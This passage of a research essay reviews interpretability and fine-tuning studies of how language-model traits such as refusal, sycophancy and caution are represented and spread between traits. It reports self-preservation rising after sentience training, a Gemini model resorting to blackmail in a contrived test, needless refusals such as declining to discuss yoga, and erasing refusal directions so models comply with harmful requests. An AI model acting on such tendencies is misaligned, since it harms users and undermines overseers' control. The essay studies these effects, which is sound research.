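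Failing to find a direction doesn't prove there is none. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a direction the standard method can't extract may still be recoverable from a related fine-tuned version of the model.

To compare two tracks of a trait, researchers usually compute the cosine of the angle between their directions. Suppose, unrealistically, that each activation has only three numbers. The average activation is (5, 2, 1) when the model refuses a dangerous request and (2, 2, −3) when it answers a harmless one, so the direction for refusing is a = (3, 0, 4). Similar averages for flagging doubtful facts are (4, 5, 2) and (0, 2, 2), so that direction is b = (4, 3, 0). Both have length 5, and

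cosine = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b) = (3×4 + 0×3 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.48

If the directions for two tracks, a and b, have a cosine of 0.48, moving the activations 5 units along a also moves them 2.4 units along b. In a network with 4,096 numbers per activation, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value. A cosine of 0.48 would be far above chance, so the two tracks would have something in common, though we couldn't tell what from the cosine alone.

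Directions can also differ because researchers computed them differently. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions for refusing to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. One, computed as a difference of averages, had 96% of its length in a plane where the activations for wrong answers varied a great deal. The other, fitted to separate individual cases, had only 47% there.

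### Whether one direction is enough

For many traits, adding one direction to a model's activations is enough to change the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues found persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and later for four more traits, including humour and apathy. They could use the first three vectors to control those traits and to predict how narrow fine-tuning would change them. If fine-tuning moves a model's activations along the sycophancy vector, for instance, the model should become more sycophantic. However, activations tend to shift along these vectors together during fine-tuning, so a change along one may partly reflect a change in another.

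More than one direction can also be enough to steer the same trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits from copies of OLMo-3 saved throughout its training. They could extract some of these vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Later vectors generally worked better.

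That early start supports the Persona Selection Model, in which post-training selects among characters the model already has. It is weaker evidence that each trait has a single direction, because the early vector may work only through the part it shares with the later one. Researchers could test this by subtracting the shared part and checking whether the remainder still steers the model.

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other part of caution. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous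 and potentially harmful".

Later work found different directions for different kinds of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven directions, including ones for dangerous requests, requests too vague to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that look dangerous. Most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. But adding almost any of these directions made a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The manner of refusal varied by direction. The direction for vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, while directions for dangerous requests produced warnings about harm or illegality.

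The similarity is partly a result of how strongly Joad and colleagues steered the models. At the strength they report, one model refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction they used, so the directions' effects could differ only slightly. But the trade-off was much the same at lower strengths, which makes a common mechanism more likely. Using a sparse autoencoder, they also found a small set of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and many features specific to one or a few kinds.

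Justified and needless refusals, which are correlated across models, also appear to share some basis within a single model, which supports the hierarchical view.

Two directions can produce the same behaviour in different ways. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* steered a model on questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. One direction moved the model's activations towards those of its ordinary refusals. Another moved them to a different state, dominated by the features of a refusal's opening words. Both made the model refuse, and the resulting behaviour was indistinguishable. So a direction can be sufficient for a trait without being part of how the model normally produces it.

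Researchers would have to test tracks that were not used to find the direction to show that it is sufficient for caution as a whole. They could compute a direction from refusals alone, add a modest amount of it, and see whether the model also flags doubtful dates and asks before deleting folders more often. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of the change came from merely disturbing the network.

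### Whether the trait depends on that direction

Arditi and colleagues also found that erasing their direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. They therefore called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that this direction is the only one. They searched for directions that had the desired effects on refusal, rather than subtracting averages. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every sampled direction controlled refusal to some degree. They also found several directions that were independent in the strict sense that erasing one barely changed how strongly the others appeared in the activations at any layer.

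These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. If two switches are wired in series, a lamp needs both to light, so finding a second switch doesn't show that the first was unnecessary. If they are wired in parallel, either can keep the lamp on. The independent directions seem to work at least partly in parallel, because erasing several together had a larger effect than erasing one. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target answers, and they caution that the directions may therefore not capture fully distinct mechanisms.

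Wollschläger and colleagues also measured how erasing refusal affects truthfulness, which bears on the other tracks of caution. In seven models, erasing the original refusal direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, by 3 to 8 points. The drop was about 40% smaller on average when they erased a direction optimised to leave other behaviour unchanged. So some of the apparent link between refusal and truthfulness came from an imprecise direction, and the remaining link is fairly weak. Refusal strictness was also almost unrelated to truthfulness across models.

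Other kinds of refusal depend less on the direction for dangerous requests. When Joad and colleagues erased that direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Needless refusals on safety grounds nearly disappeared along with the justified ones, so those two tracks seem to share a basis.

Networks may also have backups. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) that found refusal features which stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. To test convincingly whether a direction is necessary, researchers would therefore need to erase it, check all four tracks of caution, and then search again for anything that still controls them. If the model stopped refusing but still flagged doubtful facts and asked before deleting folders, the direction would be necessary for refusal but not for caution.

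### Recognising harm and declining to help

Refusing a dangerous request involves at least representing the request as harmful and declining it, and a network could handle these two steps separately. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found a separate direction for each. The direction for harmfulness came from the end of the user's request, and the one for refusal from just before the model's answer. Even when a user had tricked a model into complying, the model could still represent the request as harmful.

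Caution might therefore be unified by a representation of harm. Just as one belief explains what Ryle's man does on thin ice, this representation could help explain both refusing and asking before a deletion, even if the model produces those two responses in different ways. Researchers could test this by weakening the representation and checking whether the model asks less often before irreversible actions.

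A model's persona can also affect whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two models towards a compliant persona, and both refused far less often. The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction (cosines of −0.18 and −0.28), so the steering wasn't simply cancelling refusal. Refusals returned when the researchers removed the persona direction at a suitable layer, but not when they removed a random direction. They conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

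The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. In the Llama model, removing the persona direction worked best at the same layer where Zhong and Li had added it, which amounts to undoing the steering. Removing it two layers later is a more informative test, and it still brought the refusal rate back to 86%, compared with 97% originally. The steering also did some general damage, since more than half of the steered model's answers were incoherent rather than compliant.

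Still, the experiment shows that directions nearly at right angles can affect the same behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that erasing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. A low cosine similarity between two traits' directions is therefore not enough to show that the traits are independent. Vennemeyer and colleagues were right to steer praise and agreement as well as compare their directions.

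### How prompted traits shift safety representations

Some instructions about character affect refusals without mentioning refusal. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, instructed three models to adopt each of 15 traits, including hostile roles, ordinary jobs such as paediatrician, and personality traits such as bluntness. On average, an instruction changed whether the model refused for 9% to 18% of harmful requests and 11% to 21% of harmless ones.

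Cao measured how each instruction shifted the average activation on harmful requests. Most instructions moved it towards the average for harmless requests, making the two kinds of request harder to tell apart. The shifts for different traits also had much in common, with four dimensions capturing 78%, 79% and 77% of the variance among them in the three models. Many traits therefore seem able to influence caution through a few shared channels, and there would be little reason to expect this from a collection of unrelated habits.

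With only 15 traits, however, a few dimensions were certain to capture a substantial share of the variance. Subtracting the average shift leaves at most 14 dimensions, so four would capture about 29% of the variance even if it were spread evenly. The traits also came from three families of five, and traits in the same family tended to produce similar shifts. A larger and more varied list might need many more dimensions.

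Cao then trained the models to keep their activations in those four dimensions close to their values without any trait. This cut the rate of changed decisions by more than half in every model, for both harmful and harmless requests, so the dimensions probably affect refusals. But the dimensions describe how other traits influence the model's handling of dangerous requests, so they don't show that flagging doubtful facts or asking before a deletion has the same basis.

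### Why a direction is not yet a basis in the weights

Even a direction that is both necessary and sufficient could depend on several unrelated sets of weights. Suppose that the amount h of a "hold back" direction in a cautious model's activations is a sum of four signals:

h = danger + doubt + irreversibility + alarming words

Suppose also that separate weights compute each signal, and that the model holds back whenever h is above 1. Adding 2 to h makes it hold back on every track, and setting h to 0 stops it from holding back on any, so the direction is both sufficient and necessary for holding back. Yet training could remove the signal for alarming words and leave the other three alone, as the company wants, because the four tracks share only the last part of their basis and have separate first parts.

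Fine-tuning can also change a trait without altering the weights that carry it out. *Where is the Mind?* describes persona vectors as gateways to ways of answering that the weights already contain. When a model fine-tuned on insecure code names dictators it would invite to dinner, it could hardly have learned that answer from the code, so the training presumably made existing malicious answers more likely. One common form of fine-tuning can learn to add a fixed vector to the activations. If that vector lies along the evil direction, the training has the same effect as steering. The changed weights would then mainly trigger the trait, and other weights would carry it out.

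*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives mathematically that, under its assumptions, the change in weights that gives a model a persona approximately amplifies one direction in the activations. But it assumes, as a simplification, that such changes act mainly within a few dimensions, so the result is not independent evidence that traits are simple.

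A more direct approach is to look for the weights themselves. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different Ye from the one who reviewed sycophancy) ran a model on examples of a personality type and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average strength of its input. They kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. Without further training, the remaining subnetwork showed the chosen personality better than the full model did when told to adopt it. The subnetworks for opposite types, such as introvert and extravert, differed in only about 0.75% to 1.34% of their weights.

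Opposite personalities therefore seem to use mostly the same weights. But 1% of a model with 13 billion weights is 130 million, which could hold many separate mechanisms. The overlap is also unsurprising, because weights that matter for writing any sensible sentence will score highly for both types. The method chose weights by how active their inputs were, not by testing which ones the trait depends on.

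A better experiment would use only one track, such as refusals of dangerous requests, to identify a small set of weights, and then reset those weights to their values before safety training. If the set is the basis of caution as a whole, the other three tracks should weaken too, while unrelated abilities stay intact. Researchers could then transplant the set into an otherwise identical copy that lacks caution and see whether all four tracks return. Random sets of the same size would provide a comparison. If only some tracks changed, that would favour a partly shared basis.

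### Whether the same basis recurs across models

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 of their models, but this doesn't show that the models share a basis for refusal. They applied the same procedure to each model, and different mechanisms could all have produced a suitable direction. Researchers also can't compute a cosine between directions in two models when their activations differ in size, as in Zhong and Li's models, where one has 3,584 numbers per activation and the other has 4,096. Even when the sizes match, the tenth number in one model may be unrelated to the tenth in the other.

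Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing how models arrange a set of characters. According to *Where is the Mind?*, they had three models play 275 characters and averaged each model's activations for each character. In all three, the main axis of variation ran from characters like teacher and librarian to characters like ghost and demon. The characters' positions on this axis correlated above 0.92 across the models.

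The rest of the arrangement was less similar. Capturing 70% of the variation between characters took four dimensions in one model, eight in another and 19 in the third. The second axis ran roughly from groups to individuals in two of the models, and from informal to systematic characters in the other. The broad contrast between an assistant and other characters therefore recurs, but this does not show that caution has the same basis in every model. The two kinds of sycophancy were closely linked in Gemma but much less so in Llama, which is a reason to expect differences.

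To test this directly, researchers could first learn a mapping from one model's activations to another's, using ordinary text unrelated to caution. They could then use the mapping to transfer a direction for caution and add it to the second model's activations. If it changed all four tracks in similar proportions, the models would probably organise caution in similar ways. If it changed only refusals, they would share a basis for refusing but perhaps not for the rest of caution. Either result would leave open whether caution is unified within each model, because the same disposition can have different bases in different things.

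## What happens to other traits when one is trained

One way to find out how a model's traits are connected is to strengthen a different trait in each of many copies, then measure all the other traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for 24 traits, including agreeableness, sycophancy, power-seeking and a tendency to claim to be sentient. They call the change in one trait when they target another "spillover". Earlier experiments had mostly followed the effects of one trait at a time.

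### Raising one trait and measuring the rest

Hunter and colleagues raised each trait in four ways:

- They instructed the model to show the trait.
- They put eight example answers that showed the trait into the prompt.
- They fine-tuned the model on 50 such answers.
- They used reinforcement learning, with a score for the trait as the reward.

The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base model it was made from, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B. They dropped 24 of the 240 runs because those runs barely changed the targeted trait. They also fine-tuned models to weaken seven of the traits.

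Each trait had at least 100 test questions of its own. The language model GPT-5.6-luna first checked whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait and, if it did, scored the answer from 0 to 100. To separate the traits, the researchers had also scored every example answer on every other trait. If a question's answers also differed on several unintended traits, they replaced it with one that better isolated the intended trait.

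The calculation of spillover starts by converting each score s:

converted score = ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

The conversion stretches the two ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40, while a rise from 85 to 95 adds 1.15, because a model that is already very honest has little room to become more so. The researchers then average the converted scores over a trait's test questions and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the converted scores for that trait:

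spillover from A to B = (B's average after raising A − B's average before) / σ

A spillover of 1 therefore means that raising A moved the typical answer on B by one standard deviation.

The other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target (the median ratio was 0.27), and they tended to move further in runs that moved the target further. The average ignores the direction of each change, so even random changes would make it greater than zero. The result therefore may not show a middle ground between one character, which should move more or less as a whole, and separate habits, which shouldn't affect one another at all. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on neutral answers, written to bring out no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved the traits about half as far as training on a different trait typically did.

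### What predicts the spillover

The researchers tested several forecasts of how fine-tuning one trait would change the others. For each forecast, they ranked all the pairs of traits by predicted change and by actual change, then correlated the two rankings.

| Forecast of fine-tuning spillover | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
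| Drift | 0.58 |
| Reward-based training of the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

The drift forecast does not use information about which trait the researchers trained. To predict how training for honesty will affect narcissism, it uses the average change in narcissism across all the runs that trained other traits. It predicted changes as well as the forecast based on instructing the same model to show the trait, so much of what looks like a link between two traits is a change that would have happened whichever trait the researchers trained. If the three models drift in similar ways, the top figure of 0.71 must also partly reflect this drift.

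Spillover also depends on the method used to raise a trait. Spillover from reward-based training resembled spillover from the same training on other models (0.63) more than it resembled spillover from fine-tuning. Spillover from examples in the prompt predicted fine-tuning spillover well in the base model (0.67) but hardly at all in its post-trained version (0.16). If each trait were tied to a fixed set of others, the method should matter less.

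For the human forecast, Claude Opus 5.5 used a list of published findings to estimate how strongly the corresponding human traits correlate. The forecast worked best for effects on traits like narcissism and power-seeking, and failed for effects on self-preservation, which has no obvious human equivalent. It also missed some very large effects. For example, training models to sound certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 on average, but the forecast was about zero.

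Many of the effects were lopsided. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. A correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, so human correlations couldn't have predicted this.

### Three factors in copies of one model

Hunter and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits for each model separately, using 73 to 89 altered versions of that model as the population. These versions all come from one developer, so differences between companies can't produce the factors. The researchers first subtracted each method's average spillover, which removes most of the drift.

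They found three factors:

- The first covers narcissism, claims of superintelligence, a liking for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy.
- The second covers agreeableness and care for users and animals, with punitiveness and spitefulness at the opposite end.
- The third covers honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

Agreeableness loads on the second factor at 0.88 and care for users at 0.83. Multiplying the loadings gives the correlation that this factor implies:

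0.88 × 0.83 = 0.73

So versions of a model that became more agreeable usually became more caring too. The same calculation for agreeableness and punitiveness, which has a loading of −0.68, gives −0.60. The full implied correlations would also include the products of the two traits' loadings on the other factors, but Hunter and colleagues' table gives only each trait's main loading.

The three factors were nearly the same in all three models, with a cosine of at least 0.92 between each model's loadings and the average of the other two. With randomly shuffled data, the cosine rarely exceeded 0.58. This is good support for the hierarchical view, and better than a comparison of finished products could provide. However, the number of factors depends on pooling the four methods. When the researchers used only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait, the data supported just one or two factors.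 For Nemotron, comparison with random data also favoured four factors rather than three.

The analysis provides little evidence about whether caution is a single trait. Hunter and colleagues left out certainty and compliance with harmful requests, the two traits closest to flagging doubtful facts and refusing dangerous requests, because neither trait corresponds well to human personality traits.

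### Cooperation without care

People would expect a helpful assistant to care about the user and to cooperate. None of the 24 traits is called helpfulness, but care for users falls under the second factor and cooperation under the third. Sycophancy, which users can mistake for helpfulness, falls under the first factor, alongside narcissism.

Averaged over the three models, fine-tuning for cooperation lowered care for users and agreeableness by 0.52 each. It raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests, such as requests to sabotage or retaliate against someone, by 0.84. The forecast from human psychology was wrong about the direction of all four changes.

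The fall of 0.52 in care for users after cooperation training is weak evidence that the two traits are opposed in these models, because drift could explain it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run lowered care by 0.99 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, whichever trait it targeted. The comparison is rough because the cooperation figures are averages over three models, but those models might have lost at least as much care if trained on something else. Perhaps cooperation training even raises care slightly, and drift outweighs the gain.

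Training for cooperation did not also increase care for users, so these two parts of helpfulness fail the test of changing together. The reverse experiment, training for care and measuring cooperation, can be assessed only in the base model. Fine-tuning failed to raise care in Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, perhaps because both already scored highly on it.

Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim sentience, and the models scored 1.10 higher on self-preservation, the largest effect of a harmless-looking trait on a worrying one. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4.1 expressed sadness about being shut down after learning to claim consciousness. The Persona Selection Model could have predicted this effect, because stories about conscious machines that fear being switched off are common. The three factors could not have predicted it, because self-preservation hardly loads on any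 of them.

Training on good traits can also have good side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement-learning run at OpenAI with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations and significantly worse on three. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on coding tasks.

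This looks like the reverse of the cooperation result, but the two experiments differ. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded many traits at once, in situations that called for judgement, so a model couldn't score well just by going along with people. Their comparison model also had just as much training, so any drift from further training itself should affect both models and cancel out. Hunter and colleagues instead measured the effects of training cooperation against a model with no further training.

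### Whether joint change means a shared basis

Suppose training a model for agreeableness reliably makes it care more about its users. The natural explanation is that the two traits share a basis in the weights, though the shared weights may have little to do with either trait.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that some spillover is unavoidable under certain conditions. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that affect the answers to the training examples. To a first approximation, a small change Δ in the weights changes the answer to any other question x by

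change in answer to x = Jₓ · Δ

where Jₓ lists how sensitive that answer is to each weight. If the answer to x depends on the weights that moved, it will usually change too. Awasthi and colleagues derive a minimum for the average change over a set of other questions. The minimum grows with the overlap between the directions that matter for those questions and the directions that matter for the training examples. Merely keeping the change in the weights small doesn't get rid of it.

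The proof covers fine-tuning on a few examples with a simple measure of error, and the tests of it used much simpler networks than language models. But it shows why the inference is weak. Two traits could overlap because both depend on the weights that control tone or sentence length. They would then share part of a basis without being parts of one disposition.

This picture also predicts that training trait a and measuring b should give an effect with at least the same sign as training b and measuring a, because the overlap of their sensitivities, Jₐ · J_b, is the same whichever trait we train. In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, how much training one trait changed another predicted the reverse effect fairly well for reward-based training (0.56) but poorly for fine-tuning (0.18). Fine-tuning uses a separate set of written answers for each trait, while reward-based training uses the model's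 own answers, so perhaps much of the asymmetry comes from what the written answers contain.

### Cues in the training answers

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never show one trait alone. An answer that shows cooperation also has a tone and a length, and may suggest an attitude to rules. A model that copies all of this will change in several ways at once, even if it has a separate basis for each. Filtering the questions reduced this problem, but it could only catch cues that showed up in the scores for the other traits.

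Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a fine-tuned model's behavior depends heavily on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the average training question. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 at the layer where it was strongest. Rewriting the training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by about half on average. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that misalignment spreads more readily when training and test prompts have a similar structure.

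Li and colleagues also found that the direction for misalignment depends on the training examples. In one model, the directions from training on bad medical advice and on insecure code had a cosine similarity of about −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, since different examples could bring out different personas, but it does count against a single basis for all bad behaviour.

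Even so, how far a behaviour spreads must depend on which part of the network learned it, as well as on the training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, when the rate of unsafe advice on one was plotted against the rate on the other, all five models fell close to a single line, after a transformation that stretches rates near 0% and 100%. When they trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the line for advice on do-it-yourself jobs had a slope of 0.63. When they trained only the last three layers on the same examples, the slope was 0.37.

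For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour spread almost completely to new subjects. Because both results concern one trait across several subjects, they don't establish that a model that becomes sycophantic also acquires other traits.

### The model that wrote the answers

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers in Hunter and colleagues' main experiment, so all three models learned from nearly the same writer. This could have made their spillover look more alike, which makes the correlation of 0.71 between models weaker evidence for a common organisation of traits than it seems. However, system prompts involve no training answers, and their spillover was even more similar across models, with a correlation of 0.83. The models therefore probably associate traits in similar ways, at least when following instructions.

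In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers directly tested the influence of the writer, the model that produces the training answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers by three models, none of which was instructed to show any trait. Llama's traits tended to move towards the writer's. The correlation between the writer's difference from Llama and Llama's change was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron it was 0.38, no better than chance.

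The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a similar influence on more specific behaviours. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 fixed prompts and varied only which model wrote the answers. Flash doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test after training on a larger Gemini model's answers, but mostly did neither after training on answers from other companies' models. Its tendency to express distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. The team takes this as evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" variable that carries all of the answering model's traits.

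When the team removed prompts that mentioned dates from the training data, Gemini still doubted the year almost as often. It largely stopped when they kept those prompts but trained on another model's answers. Apparently, milder signs of the same behaviour elsewhere in the data were enough to sustain it.

The writer's influence can survive even in text with no visible connection to the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a model that its favourite colour was, for example, emerald, had it generate lists of numbers, and then trained a copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy became more likely to name emerald as its favourite colour, but its preference for green could grow even more. In 75% of 900 such tests with colours, cities and animals, some other answer, usually a related one, gained more than the intended answer.

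The related preferences moved together early in training and became more distinct later, so a brief fine-tuning run, such as one on 50 answers, may exaggerate how closely traits are linked. But a favourite colour is much simpler than a character trait, and Zhao and Zhong studied only cases where the writer and the learner started as the same model.

### Drift towards the base model

The simplest explanation of drift is that further training undoes some of what post-training taught. Qwen3.5-9B's drift fits this well. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and Qwen3.5-9B, and at 0.72 after adjusting for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals while the model still represents harmful requests as harmful, according to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades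 under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026).

But the effect of training on neutral answers was much smaller than the drift:

| Change in Qwen3.5-9B | Neutral training | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of sentience | +0.15 | +0.72 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| Care for users | −0.34 | −0.99 |

For these three traits, training on neutral answers accounts for between a fifth and a third of the drift. The rest must come from something that the trait examples share and the neutral ones lack. Any strong trait, even a pleasant one, may be unusual in an assistant, so that learning it makes the model less like a typical assistant in other ways too. Drift would then be partly a change of character and not just an effect of further training.

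The fall in care for users also depends on which traits the researchers chose. Drift is an average over the other traits on the list, many of which are unpleasant, such as spitefulness and narcissism. A list of mostly kind traits might well have produced a smaller fall. Qwen3.5-9B-Base is a useful check on the explanation that training wears away earlier post-training, because it has had none.

### Overlap in judging

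Two traits can also appear to move together because the judge doesn't distinguish them well. If GPT-5.6-luna marked every curt answer as both disagreeable and uncaring, a model that only became curt would seem to have become less agreeable and less caring. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of language models as judges, notes that such judges often conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

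Essay graders know a version of this as the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every separate mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays and found that scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect. Hunter and colleagues went further in one respect by giving each trait its own test questions, so the judge doesn't score the same answer for both agreeableness and care. A change of tone across all of a model's answers could still affect both scores.

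Reward-based training is especially vulnerable to this problem because the judge's score is also the reward. If the judge mistakes boasting for a liking for risk and vice versa, training on either score will raise the other. That would make the spillover symmetric, as Hunter and colleagues found it to be in reward-based training. So the symmetry I might otherwise count as evidence of a shared basis could partly reflect how the judge scores.

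Hunter and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescore 1,200 answers, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.92. The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but both judges could make the same mistake. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, warn that agreement between judges isn't evidence that they measure the right thing. On five public sets of judgements, they could reproduce 55% to 67% of the verdicts from surface features alone. For this reason Contreras used human ratings rather than model judges' ratings as the main standard. Hunter and colleagues compared their judge with people only in spot-checks.

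### Opposites that were not opposite inside

If a factor such as care versus punitiveness had a single basis, we might expect training on its two ends to push a model's activations in opposite directions. Hunter and colleagues tested this on an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with an earlier version of their dataset. They fine-tuned 24 copies on different traits and measured how each copy's average activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts.

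All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, including pairs of traits that were opposites in behaviour, largely because every shift contained a common component that made up about half of its length. After the researchers removed that component, the behavioural opposites were still no more opposed than random pairs. Of the six behavioural factors in that earlier dataset, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

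This is evidence against the simple view that a single setting in the network controls each factor. It isn't decisive, because neutral prompts may give a model little occasion to show spite or care, and the relevant activations might differ only when it shows one of them. The six factors also differ from the three that the researchers found later, and nobody has repeated the test on the newer models.

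The common component also needs careful interpretation, because fine-tuning tends to use certain directions whatever the data, which produces some overlap. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the weight changes from training small models on unrelated data. The changes used some of the same directions but were nearly orthogonal, with cosines between 0.001 and 0.006.

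### One run for each trait

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. The results of fine-tuning depend partly on chance, for example on the order of the training data. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when the same training was repeated with different random seeds.

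Such noise should usually weaken the correlations between forecasts and results. But it could strengthen the factors, because all of a run's scores come from the same altered model. If an accident of training made one copy both colder and more punitive, the two traits would seem linked. This is unlikely to explain the factors as a whole, because the three models agree, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single pair of traits in a single model.

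The researchers add that some traits are related by definition, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, and that three models from two families may not represent the rest. They call the Persona Selection Model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". The changes partly resemble human personality, which supports the theory, but no method predicted spillover very accurately, and the theory doesn't explain why the method of raising a trait matters so much.

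The second objection is less damaging than it looks. A written answer is richer evidence about a character than a reward is, so under the theory we should expect fine-tuning and reward-based training to suggest somewhat different characters. The poor predictions are a bigger problem, because a theory of character ought to improve on intuition about which traits go together. When Hunter and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to base its forecast on persona theory, it did no better than when it was given no theory.

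### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Some of the confounds would be fairly cheap to remove. Researchers could train one copy of a model to show more of trait A and another to show less of it, using the same prompts and the same writer. Changes that come from the writer's style, or from training as such, should be much the same in both copies, so subtracting one result from the other removes them:

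effect of A on B = (change in B after raising A − change in B after lowering A) / 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that care for users falls by 0.5 after training for cooperation and by 0.9 after training against it. The formula gives (−0.5 + 0.9)/2, or +0.2. Cooperation would then raise care slightly, but a general fall of 0.7 under both kinds of training would have hidden the increase. Hunter and colleagues already have both kinds of run for seven traits, so they could apply the formula without new training. The formula assumes that raising and lowering a trait have equal and opposite effects, which won't hold for a trait near the end of its scale.

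A fuller experiment would also vary which model writes the training answers. For each trait, several models from different companies would answer the same prompts, and the researchers would train on each set of answers separately. They would repeat every run with several random seeds and have people score a sample of the answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds in its study of cognitive biases. If agreeableness and care rose together regardless of who wrote or scored the answers, the link would very probably come from the model being trained.

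If training a model to be more agreeable also makes it care more about users, researchers could test whether the two traits share a basis by resetting only the weights that account for the increase in agreeableness and checking whether care for users falls back too.

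## Whether training can move linked traits apart

Researchers may be able to design training that separates traits that usually change together. For example, a developer might want a model that writes insecure code to test a security scanner, but without the malice that training on insecure code tends to bring. The difficulty of training one trait without the other is evidence about how the two are connected.

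### Asking for the unwanted trait

The simplest method is inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model on examples with an added instruction to show the trait they don't want it to keep, then test it without the instruction.

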